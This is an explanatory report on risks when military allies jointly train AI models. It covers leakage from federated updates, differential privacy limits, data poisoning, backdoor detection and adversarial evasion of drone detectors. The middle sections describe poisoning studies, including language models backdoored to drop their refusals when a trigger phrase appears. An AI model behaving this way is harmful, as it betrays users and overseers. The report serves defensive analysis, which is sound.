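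The result holds only if the model's first layer connects every pixel to every neuron and each update comes from a single training step. Drone detectors usually begin instead with a layer that looks at small patches of the image, and in federated averaging each ally normally takes many steps before sending an update. The attack also works on tables of measurements, so allies who jointly train a simple model on radar or engine data may be more vulnerable to it.

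Object detectors have done better against a slower attack, in which the attacker starts from random noise, calculates the update that noise would have produced, and keeps adjusting the noise to match the real update. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried this on three detectors. They made the attack easier by using one image at a time and supplying the correct labels, but from ordinary training updates they recovered only noise or a faint overall colour. The attacker had no reliable direction to follow, because in 88–97% of their comparisons, depending on the detector, the best of ten random changes improved the match more than a step towards the true image did.

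One detector did leak faint but visible shapes when the researchers switched it to an unusual training setting. In a separate test on an image classifier, whether the attack worked depended on the order of operations inside the model. Allies would therefore have to test the exact model and settings they plan to use. The researchers excluded two stronger opponents: a server operator who tampers with the model, and an attacker with a generator trained on similar pictures. Most of the researchers work for Scaleout, a Swedish company that sells federated learning.

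*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tests an attacker of the second kind. The participants fine-tune vision transformers through small add-on matrices and share only the updates to those matrices. Even though these updates are smaller, the attack reconstructed pictures from batches of 4 and 16, using an image generator trained on similar pictures rather than the victim's own. An attacker could realistically have such a generator for military images, since an intelligence service can collect plenty of public photographs of tanks.

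*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that the noise-matching attack also becomes less effective with larger batches, higher-resolution images and better-trained models, and that doubling the resolution weakens it more than doubling the batch size. Keeping the batch size secret is less useful. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) found that an attacker who moderately overestimates it generally does as well as one who knows it, or better. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that attackers can also accumulate information over many rounds, and that language models leak text in similar ways.

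The evidence suggests that nobody is likely to recover usable pictures when a modern drone detector is trained on large batches and the server operator follows the rules. Officials may still not accept the risk. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmissions after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the model's weights might expose patients' information, and the providers did not extend the project.

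Membership inference, the test for whether a certain image was in the training set, can work because a model is often more confident about images it has trained on. Participants can defend themselves by holding back some of their examples in each round, but then the model learns from less data. *United We Defend* (2026) reports that in tests of such a joint defence, accuracy fell by 0.01 when the defenders held 20% of the training data and by 0.07 when they held half. Every member of an alliance might want this protection, so the loss of accuracy could be greater still.

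In property inference, an attacker tries to learn about a dataset as a whole without seeing any individual image. The attacker could train one set of models on mostly snowy images and another on mostly desert images, learn how their updates differ, and then look for the same pattern in an ally's updates. A sudden shift towards snow might show that the ally had started watching the Arctic.

### Differential privacy and its military limit

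The most rigorous protection against leaks about individual records is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result or model. A training procedure M that includes some randomness satisfies it, for a chosen number ε (epsilon), if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for any set S of possible results:

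Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one record can make a given result at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0, the record has no effect. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72, so if an opponent thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain photograph was in the training set, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 73%. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the limit guarantees very little. Developers achieve the guarantee by capping how far a single image can move the weights, then adding enough random noise to mask that movement. A smaller ε needs more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

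Adding too little noise to an update leaves it unsafe. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) reconstructs training images from updates that each participant had already added noise to, and its attack works best on small batches.

A deeper problem for military use is that differential privacy protects single records, while a military secret is often a fact spread over thousands of them. Every frame from a secret camera reflects its resolution, and every frame from a surveillance flight reveals something about the area under watch, so removing one frame hides neither. If two datasets differ in k records, the guarantee allows the probability of a given result to differ by a factor of up to e^(kε). At ε = 1, that factor is about 7 for two frames, 22,000 for ten, and a 435-digit number for the thousand frames in 40 seconds of video.

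Treating everything from one country as a single record would hide most of what the allies wanted to learn, because with three allies the noise would have to hide a third of the data or more. Phone companies can do something like this with each user's data because hiding one user among a million takes little noise. An ally with this kind of secret may do better with cruder measures before training starts, such as reducing every image to a resolution that is already public knowledge and leaving out whole locations.

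### Has anyone done it across a border?

Defence organisations tested federated learning in 2025 and 2026, but no public account describes a trial in which two governments jointly trained a military model without exchanging their data. Secret trials may exist.

The best-documented case is from within the United States. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) reports that the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories, which work on nuclear weapons, jointly trained a prototype language model called Chandler. Each laboratory kept its own datasets, and open-source software averaged the weights after each pass through the data. The laboratories have not published accuracy figures and are still researching how to keep the model from memorising its training data.

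NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, selected Scaleout's FEDAIR project in February 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). Oracle, which supplied the portable computers, describes a demonstration in which drones and ground units trained models locally and nearby command centres combined the updates, even when cut off from headquarters. In *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), Scaleout says it has also run federated training across several sites in live exercises with real drone video. None of these accounts mentions data from a second country, and all come from the company, its supplier or the university where it began. Scaleout has since formed a partnership with AI Verse, a company in another country, but governments have not yet tested the technology together.

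AUKUS has gone further across borders, using simpler methods. In a 2023 trial in England, the partners exchanged AI models and retrained models while the drones were in flight, according to Breaking Defense. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reports that they also shared AI training data in 2026, during a three-week drone swarm experiment near Copehill Down, a British army training site. Soldiers added images of battlefield objects, and the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) says that repeated corrections made the models better at finding targets in woodland. Neither government gives figures or mentions federated learning. In Verma and colleagues' terms, AUKUS has tried model sharing and data sharing, but apparently not the repeated averaging that would let each country keep its images.

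Three close allies who are building a dataset together on one training area may not need federated learning. It would be more useful where partners trust each other less, or where the law keeps their data at home. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) makes that case for Asia and the Pacific, where it finds the method underused against shared security threats, and suggests that Australia take the lead. Its main success story is a Taiwanese financial company's fraud detection model, a very different setting from a military alliance. The American laboratories are a better guide to the paperwork involved, since all three needed a memorandum of understanding before they could send each other weights, even though they work for the same government agency.

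## When is it safe to train on an ally's data?

Whatever method allies use to train a model together, each relies on examples that someone else collected and labelled. Some labels will be wrong because an analyst mistook a fuel tanker for a launcher, and others could be wrong because an intruder changed them. Allies can use simple arithmetic to judge whether data with honest mistakes is still worth having, but this doesn't work when someone has deliberately changed the labels.

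### Pooling data that contains honest mistakes

Verma and colleagues give a rule for when an ally should accept a partner's data. They start from the coupon collector's problem, a puzzle about how many random cards someone must draw to complete a set. A model likewise has to come across every pattern it needs to learn, and a wrong label is a wasted draw. Write Q for the number of training examples and ν (the Greek letter nu) for the noise rate, the share of examples with wrong labels. They estimate the model's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, as

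precision = 1 − C × e^(−2Q(1 − ν))

where C is a constant that depends on the task. Their upper limit on recall has the same form, with a different constant and without the 2. Since Q(1 − ν) is simply the number of correct examples, both measures improve as that number grows. An ally should therefore pool its data if

Q_new × (1 − ν_new) > Q_old × (1 − ν_old)

where "old" is its own dataset and "new" is the pooled one.

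Suppose an ally has 10,000 labelled frames, with 5% of the labels wrong. A partner offers 6,000 more, with 30% wrong. In the pooled set, 2,300 of the 16,000 labels are wrong, or 14.4%. But pooling also raises the number of correct labels from 9,500 to 13,700, so the rule favours it even though the partner's error rate is six times the ally's.

Now suppose that the ally already holds 5,000 of those 6,000 frames, perhaps because both governments bought the same satellite images, and that the merging software replaces the ally's labels with the partner's. The merger reduces the number of correct labels on the 5,000 shared frames from 4,750 to 3,500. The other 1,000 frames add 700 correct labels. The total falls from 9,500 to 8,950, so the merger fails the rule. If the ally had kept its own labels for the shared frames, the total would have risen to 10,200. The result depends on whose labels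 are kept, so the allies need to agree on how to settle conflicting labels before they merge their data.

Verma and colleagues warn that the rule holds only when there is little noise, and a partner's data with 30% wrong labels barely meets that condition, if at all. Applied literally, the rule would also allow training on 100,000 new frames with 90% wrong labels, because 10,000 of the frames are labelled correctly.

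The rule also assumes that errors are random. Random errors partly cancel out because they push a model in different directions, but consistent errors do not. If a partner's analysts always mistake a certain inflatable decoy for a real launcher, the model will learn the same mistake, and a few hundred such labels could do more harm than 1,800 random errors.

### Why deliberate poisoning breaks the rule

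A saboteur can choose examples that all teach the model the same wrong lesson, and may not need many of them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

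A hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough for models of every size tested. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the acceptance rule counted them as noise, they would be far too few to change its result.

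Allies are more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch, and the researchers found a similar result for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a chat model to drop its refusals when a prompt contained a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed. The model behaved normally without the trigger.

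However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for more harmful behaviours or larger models. A model with 13 billion weights is also small by 2026 standards. The study did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though continued training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must commit to their examples before the defender inspects the data. It adds that attackers usually find it harder to get access to the data than to produce enough bad examples.

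The evidence on images is thinner and mixed. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning on detectors of military vehicles at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The attack used visible patches in the pictures and could succeed only after they had poisoned a substantial part of the dataset, which made them doubt that it was practical. Their dataset was small because few military images are public.

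*CIS-BA* (2025), a study of civilian video, found that poisoning about 0.9% of the training data was enough to make a backdoor in an object detector reliable, while the detector's normal performance stayed stable. The trigger was an everyday arrangement of a person and an object, so there was no odd patch for an inspector to notice.

For a pool of 16,000 frames, 0.9% is 144 frames. For a collection as large as Ukraine's five million, it would be 45,000, which is a lot for an intruder to alter unnoticed. But if detectors behave like the language models, a few hundred frames might be enough to poison either collection. It is still unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned frames matters. Pooling protects an alliance if the share matters, because every honest member's data dilutes the poison. If the number matters instead, the extra data offers no protection and each new member gives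 an attacker another way in.

### The least protected ally

Rivals may find it easier to access training data in an alliance than in a single country. Lin-Greenberg argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that they will identify members with poorly protected networks and target the data stored there. Flawed data from one state could then spread errors through the alliance's operations. Chinese hackers have done something similar in ordinary espionage, routinely targeting American defence contractors that they saw as less secure than the armed forces.

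The number of members matters even if all of them are careful. If each of n allies has a chance p of a breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, then

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, an invented but modest figure, the chance is about 6% for AUKUS's three members and about 48% (1 − 0.98^32) for NATO's 32.

Real breaches are not independent. Allies buy the same software from the same suppliers, so one flaw can expose several networks at once. Shared flaws make the chance of at least one breach lower than 48%, but several members may be breached together, which would make one ally's data a poor check on another's. Breaches are also linked because attackers learn from each attempt and move on when they fail.

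Some members may also be more likely to be breached than others. Suppose 31 allies each have a 1% chance of a breach and one has a 30% chance. The chance of at least one breach is about 49%, almost the same as when every member has a 2% chance. Leaving out the weak member's data would cut it to 27%, whereas leaving out one member would hardly help if all had the same 2% risk. An alliance therefore needs to know how its members' defences compare, which some of them may be reluctant to reveal.

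A breach also doesn't always lead to a successful poisoning, because the intruder has to change the training data, not just read it, and get the changes past whatever checks the other allies make. But a disloyal employee with the right password can change the data without breaking in.

The argument applies most strongly when every member contributes data. On Ukraine's platforms, Ukraine alone supplies the images that foreign companies train on, so a breach in Copenhagen might spoil a Danish model but would not corrupt the images in Kyiv.

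### Checking data before anyone trains on it

The main official advice on such checks is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with two other American agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Canada is the only Five Eyes member that did not co-write it. CISA, the American civilian cyber security agency, released it on 22 May 2025 and encouraged defence companies and owners of national security systems to read it, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance recommends these checks but does not require them.

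Safe training on an ally's data starts with provenance, the record of where the data came from and who has changed it. An ally should keep this record in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. Each dataset also gets a hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The owner signs the original, and anyone who later corrects a label signs the new version. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developers stop and audit everything.

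These measures show that the frames are the ones the ally signed, but not that the labels are right. If an intruder relabelled the launchers before the ally signed the file, the signature will still be valid. The ally may also have taken some of its images from public collections, which are easier to corrupt. The guidance cites research that found an attacker could gain enough control of some of these collections to poison them for between $60 and $1,000.

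Provenance records are still worth keeping because they help allies recover from tampering. If Norway finds that someone tampered with its archive in March, its partners can remove the frames it signed after that and retrain their models. Without the records, they would have to discard all of Norway's data or keep using models that might be compromised.

A full record may reveal too much, however, since it gives the place, time and sensor behind each frame. One compromise is to replace these details with codes. A recipient could then remove every frame from "source 14" without learning which aircraft that was.

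The next check is to inspect the content of the new frames while they are still in quarantine, apart from the training store. The guidance advises against storing suspicious data at all, but Liezenga and colleagues point out that a defender can learn something about an opponent's capabilities from a poisoned image. A separate store with no connection to any training run would keep suspicious data out of training while letting the defender study it.

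Inspectors can then compare the new frames with data they already trust. Verma and colleagues describe a data curator, a program that checks whether offered data is consistent with data it has already accepted as safe and has a reasonable balance of classes. The program can also require a minimum level of trust in the source. *SAGE* (2026) presents a newer method that applies the same principle, using similarity to verified examples to clean poisoned data.

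Allies want each other's data because it differs from their own, but that difference also makes poisoned data harder to screen out. If Estonia sends the first pictures of a new Russian jamming vehicle, software that screens for unusual images will flag them just as it would flag a poisoned image, so someone who knows the equipment has to decide whether to train on them.

The curator would also rate a poisoned batch as very valuable if it changed the model's decisions a lot, because Verma and colleagues define the value of new data as how far it changes those decisions, whether for better or worse. The receiving ally can partly correct for this by training one model with the new data and one without, then scoring both on test images that it labelled itself. That would expose clumsy sabotage, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test images.

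Specialised software can search for such triggers in the data. Liezenga and colleagues found existing methods inadequate for military images and built their own around an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs ordinary scenery fairly well but unfamiliar patches badly, so a large error in one part of the image may indicate a trigger. The method is easy for an ally to adopt because the autoencoder doesn't need military images for training. It showed promising results against the one attack they tested, but would probably miss a trigger like the one in *CIS-BA*, where each object in the scene is ordinary.

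The guidance's advice to add more clean data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples now looks doubtful for language models. Five months after the guidance, Souly and colleagues reported that mixing extra clean text into the training data did not help. Training on clean text afterwards did help, but slowly.

The guidance also suggests combining several models and using their consensus. Three allies could each train a detector on their own frames and accept only detections made by at least two of the three detectors. A backdoor in one ally's data would then affect only one vote. But if only Estonia has pictures of the jamming vehicle, the other two detectors would outvote the one that recognises it.

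### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

An ally that receives a finished model may never see the data it was trained on. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme with NIST from 2020 to work on this problem. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of contests. The organisers trained many models and hid backdoors, which they call trojans, in some of them. Research teams then submitted software to identify the models with backdoors.

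The two approaches that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks the model's weights for statistical oddities. It is fast but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably forces a particular answer. It takes far more computing power and relies on the trigger being small and always looking much the same.

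The organisers scored each detector by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The best trigger-inversion scores were:

| What the models did | Best AUC in each contest |
|---|---|
| Classified images (five contests) | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Found objects in images (two contests) | 0.93 and 0.96 |
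| Spotted hackers' control signals in network traffic | 0.71 |
| Generated text (large language models) | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models offers limited reassurance. Reese and colleagues themselves describe large language models as an unsolved security crisis. The winning method relied on the backdoor producing a fixed piece of text, and the programme did not cover models with more than seven billion weights. Newer attacks can use an idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

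The scores for object-detection models are more relevant to drones, but they too come from contests in which the teams could practise on similar examples. An ally's model would come without such examples. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to one contest and were very sensitive to changes in how the models had been trained. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that allies could gain by each running their own checks on the same model.

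Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that 10 out of 1,000 models have a backdoor. It will flag 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so only one alarm in 12 is correct. Some of the false alarms would point to real faults. The programme found that clean models often develop "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned by accident, such as identifying a cow from the grass around it. An opponent could exploit a natural trojan just like a planted one, but finding one is not evidence that an ally's network was breached.

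Developers who find a backdoor in a model can't yet be sure of removing it. The methods that TrojAI tested made backdoors less likely to work, but could not guarantee that they were gone. For a model that helps choose targets, it would be safer to discard the weights and train again without the suspect data. The allies would need their provenance records to identify that data.

### Hiding an update or inspecting it

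Most of these checks require someone to look at the data or the model updates. Privacy methods for joint training are designed to prevent that. Secure aggregation, for example, shows the server only the sum of the allies' updates. The official guidance recommends secure multi-party computation for training across several datasets, and elsewhere tells developers to find and remove suspicious data before training, but it does not explain how to do both. Lin-Greenberg likewise recommends secure computation so that allies will trust each other with their data, and the same article warns of poisoned data from a badly protected member.

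The conflict is clearest when the sum of the updates suddenly looks strange. The allies could repeat the round without one member, then without another, until the problem disappears. But subtracting the total without Denmark from the total with Denmark gives Denmark's update, which the system was supposed to hide.

Engineers can partly check an ally's contribution without seeing it. Cryptographic proofs let each ally show that its model update is within an agreed size limit without revealing the update itself. The limit stops one ally from overwhelming the rest, although a backdoor may need only small changes spread over many rounds of training. Alternatively, a secure enclave could run the inspection program on each ally's images and release only a pass or a fail. But analysts could not then look at a rejected image to see whether it had been sabotaged or showed a new jamming vehicle.

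A small group that already exchanges images can reasonably let a server inspect each member's updates. The AUKUS partners have shared training data directly, so inspection would reveal little more. The choice is much harder for a group the size of NATO, where members have more reason to hide their updates from one another and a saboteur has more places to get in.

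## Does a defence still work once several allies know it?

An opponent can still fool a model trained on well-checked data by giving it deceptive inputs, so allies have reason to share defences against this kind of evasion as well as data. But each government that holds a defence is another place an opponent could steal it from. How much the theft matters depends on how the defence works. Some defences make the model harder to fool even when the attacker knows how they work, while others work mainly because the attacker doesn't know about them.

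### Training a model against its attacker

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the right answers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single objective. As before, w stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, d for the attacker's change and L for the error. Developers look for

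min over w of the average of [ max over d in S of L(f(x + d; w), y) ]

S is the set of changes the defence should cover, such as making any pixel up to 3% brighter or darker. The maximum inside the brackets is the largest error an attacker can cause with a change from S. The developer chooses the weights that make this error as small as possible, which is the minimum outside the brackets.

A toy model shows how tiny changes to an image can change a model's output. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and classifies the image as showing a launcher if the total is above zero. An attacker takes an image that scores 1.5, then darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by 0.03. Nobody would notice, but the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, to −1.5, and the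 model no longer detects the launcher. Real models are more complicated than a sum, so attackers take many small steps and recalculate the most harmful direction each time. Mądry and colleagues ran this kind of attack throughout training.

Researchers tested a defended model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 46% of attacked images correctly when the attacker had the model itself, and 64% when the attacker had to work from other models. The researchers then published their code and invited others to break the defence. So the method doesn't depend on secrecy, although keeping the weights from the attacker still raised accuracy by 18 percentage points.

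Later models do better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. After years of open research, the most robust model on the main CIFAR-10 test still misclassifies a quarter of attacked images. The defended models were also less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models of the same or a similar design, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the test. Mądry and colleagues also found that a model needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images, which is a drawback for a small drone with a small processor.

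### A guarantee and its limits

After adversarial training, developers can say only that the attacks they tried failed. Randomised smoothing gives them a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how large that guarantee can be.

The software makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel in each copy. An ordinary classifier labels the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. Write σ (sigma) for the amount of noise, p_A for the probability of the winning label and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. No change to the original image smaller than the radius R can alter the answer, where

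R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. If the noise is 0.5, and the classifier labels a noisy copy "launcher" with probability 0.9 and "lorry" with probability 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The guarantee holds because the attacker's change shifts all the noisy copies by the same small amount. If the noise is large compared with that shift, the classifier receives much the same spread of copies as before, and too few votes change to alter the result.

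The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it holds even against an attacker who has the weights and knows the noise level. It also suits an alliance because an ally can check it. A Danish engineer who receives the model, for example, can calculate certificates on Danish images instead of relying on an American test report.

However, the certificate guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, even if the model has mistaken a launcher for a lorry. The software also has to estimate the two probabilities from a limited number of copies, which leaves a small chance of error that developers can reduce by using more copies.

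The guarantee also covers only pixel changes up to a certain total size, called the radius. Engineers calculate that size by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root, with brightness running from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 levels to one pixel, or about 5 levels to each of 1,000 pixels. A camouflage net that changed 2,500 pixels, about a twentieth of a typical classifier's image, by 100 levels each would produce a change of √2,500 × 100/255, or about 19.6. That is about 30 times the certified radius. The model might still recognise the launcher, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. Researchers have designed certificates for patches, but these also apply only up to a stated size.

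More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues' best model for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of ordinary images correctly, and was both correct and certified at that radius for 49%. For their best model at a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. Later methods have improved on these results, but a radius of 3 would still be far too small for the net.

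### Filters, detectors and secret settings

Other defences leave the model unchanged and filter or check the image instead. An input filter alters each image before it reaches the model, for instance by blurring or compressing it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. An attack detector is a second model that checks images for signs of tampering and flags those that show them.

Detectors can work very well against an attacker who doesn't expect them. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), attacks fooled an undefended model about 70% of the time, and a trained detector cut this to between 5% and 8%, which was better than adversarial training. But the researchers generated those attacks in other runs of the experiment, so they were not designed to get past that detector. The test also did not use military images.

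An attacker who has a copy of the detector can search for a change to the input that fools the classifier and keeps the detector's alarm score low. If the alarm goes off at 0.8, the attacker can adjust the input until it scores 0.79. Many published defences have failed against stronger attacks, often ones designed to defeat a particular defence.

A filter can also include a secret. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in a way that an opponent would find hard to copy. Attacks became much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but accuracy fell by 20%. Each ally could in principle use its own shuffle and replace it if it were stolen. Every change would mean retraining the model, though, and few commanders would accept that loss of accuracy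 for a defence they might not need.

### Using several sensors or models

An opponent may find it harder to fool a camera and a radar together than a camera alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors. They also recommend running models on the same image at several sizes, because a printed pattern tends to work only at certain scales.

Zhang and colleagues tested patches designed to hide a Jeep from detection models using a drone's camera. The attackers had complete knowledge of the models. On a computer, the patches cut the detection rate almost to zero. On the real Jeep, they interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working when the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that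 ordinary camouflage and concealment are often cheaper and more effective.

They also calculate that even a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would let the system detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds on average, which could be enough to track it. If the patch fails mainly from one angle, the detections could come in bursts separated by long gaps.

Combining sensors still largely works as a defence when opponents know about it, because an opponent who knows that a drone carries both a camera and radar still has to defeat both. The exact rule for combining them is more sensitive. For example, an opponent who learned that the software ignores the radar in built-up areas would know that fooling the camera is enough there.

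### Why an ally's copy helps the attacker

An attack designed against one model often works on another, which researchers call transfer. An attacker who has never seen the target model can train a substitute, find a change that fools it, and try the same change on the target. This works because models trained on similar images tend to rely on similar details. In the toy model above, suppose a second model's weights have the same sign as the first's for 80% of the pixels. The attacker's changes lower the second model's score at 8,000 pixels and raise it at 2,000, so the total falls by 1.8 instead of 3. A launcher that scored 1.5 would still go undetected.

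Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing more about a target. Their target was a small, undefended model that classified 73% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself, including its weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
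| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who obtained the training data and the design from an ally would have gained nearly as much as one who obtained the weights. But the model was useless under attack even when the attacker had none of these, so secrecy alone would not have protected it. The test covered only one simple model and one simple attack, and Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to repeat it on the models the Pentagon uses.

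Attacks also transfer between the larger detectors that a drone might carry. In entirely digital tests, *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, found that patterns designed against one detector also degraded others, by very different amounts. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports large drops in detection by models not used to create the camouflage.

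Suppose the United States gives Denmark a defended detector and an opponent copies it from a Danish server. The opponent can now test thousands of netting patterns without showing them to an American drone or sending a query that somebody might notice. A pattern that fools the copy will also fool the same model in every other allied force, and may fool models that allies have fine-tuned from it.

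A defender could keep spare models and switch to another if an opponent steals the first. Zhang and colleagues split their training data three ways to train three independent models. Each had less data to learn from, and they scored only 10–12% under an attack by someone with no inside knowledge, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Allies that have each trained a model on their own data already have something like spares, but they would have to be willing to lend them.

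### Openness or restraint?

Bruce Draper managed a programme on defences for AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a DARPA announcement (2021), he argues for openness by comparing the field with cryptography, where letting outsiders attack systems has improved the technology. Researchers often believe that a defence works against many attacks, then find that a small variation defeats it. It is better for a friendly university to discover such a weakness than for an enemy to do so in a war.

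The comparison with cryptography has limits. Everyone can know how a cipher works because its security depends on a key, which the owner can change in seconds. A defended model has no such key. Its weights took a long time to train, and every drone that runs the model carries a copy. Public testing has also produced ciphers that nobody can break in practice, whereas the best defended image model on Bunzel's list still gets a quarter of attacked images wrong.

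Openness also saves smaller allies the money they would otherwise spend repeating the research. Bogdanov, writing from Estonia, calls sharing critical because allies do not all have the same resources. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, recommends that governments share new attack techniques with their allies. It also warns that apparent weaknesses in military AI can damage a country's credibility with its allies, which may explain why governments hesitate to admit that a defence has failed.

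One reason for restraint is that detectors and filters lose much of their value once an opponent can study them. Another is that many forces could fail at once. Suppose ten allies have ten different defences, and an opponent has an independent 10% chance of breaking each one this year. On average, one ally will lose its defence, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If all ten adopt the same defence, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten fail together. That joint failure is worse because no force is left to cover for the others, as nine could if only one force's drones stopped detecting launchers.

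The calculation underestimates the risk to separate defences, because attacks can transfer, which makes the other defences easier to break once an opponent has broken one. It also overestimates the risk to a common defence if wider testing makes that defence stronger. If testing by ten allies cuts the chance of a break from 10% to 5%, the average number of failures also halves. Even so, a 5% chance that all ten allies' defences fail at once may be worse for an alliance than the roughly 65% chance that at least one of ten separate defences fails.

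The argument for openness is much stronger than the argument for restraint when it comes to the methods of adversarial training and smoothing. These methods are already public and don't rely on surprise, and more testers can find mistakes in how developers have applied them. Restraint makes more sense for a trained detector, its alarm threshold or a secret filter. Allies could agree on a general design and each train their own version. An intruder in one country would then have less to practise on, although attacks developed against that country's version could still work against the others.

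The weights of an adversarially trained model are the hardest case. The 18-point gap that Mądry and colleagues measured matters if the weights leak, but the model would still be far better than an undefended one. A small ally that cannot afford to train its own defended model probably gains more from receiving the weights than the alliance loses through the added risk, as long as the other members don't all rely on the same model. Letting the ally query the model instead of giving it the weights would help less than it seems to, because attackers can often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

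Whichever defence they share, allies also need a quick way to replace it. Zhang and colleagues draw this lesson from radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the advantage went to whoever noticed and responded faster. In their example of a repair, simulated metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a radar model's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. Allies that all use the same model could distribute such a repair quickly, which is a point in favour of a common defence.

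### Public toolkits and secret tests

Anyone can use the tools that Draper's programme released, so a Danish or Estonian laboratory can work with them without US permission. The programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to replace defences that stop only particular attacks with ones that work against broad categories of attack. It released Armory, a virtual test bed for trying defences against known attacks, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches. It also further developed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. Another collection contains deliberately flawed defences for researchers to practise finding faults in.

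Engineers use a toolkit to test whether their own model and defence can withstand attack, but it doesn't protect a drone by itself. GARD wound down in 2024 and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the defence department can customise them for its own needs. A DARPA official called the defences state of the art, but no public figures show how well any of them works in a fielded weapon, and there is no public sign that allies receive the customised versions.

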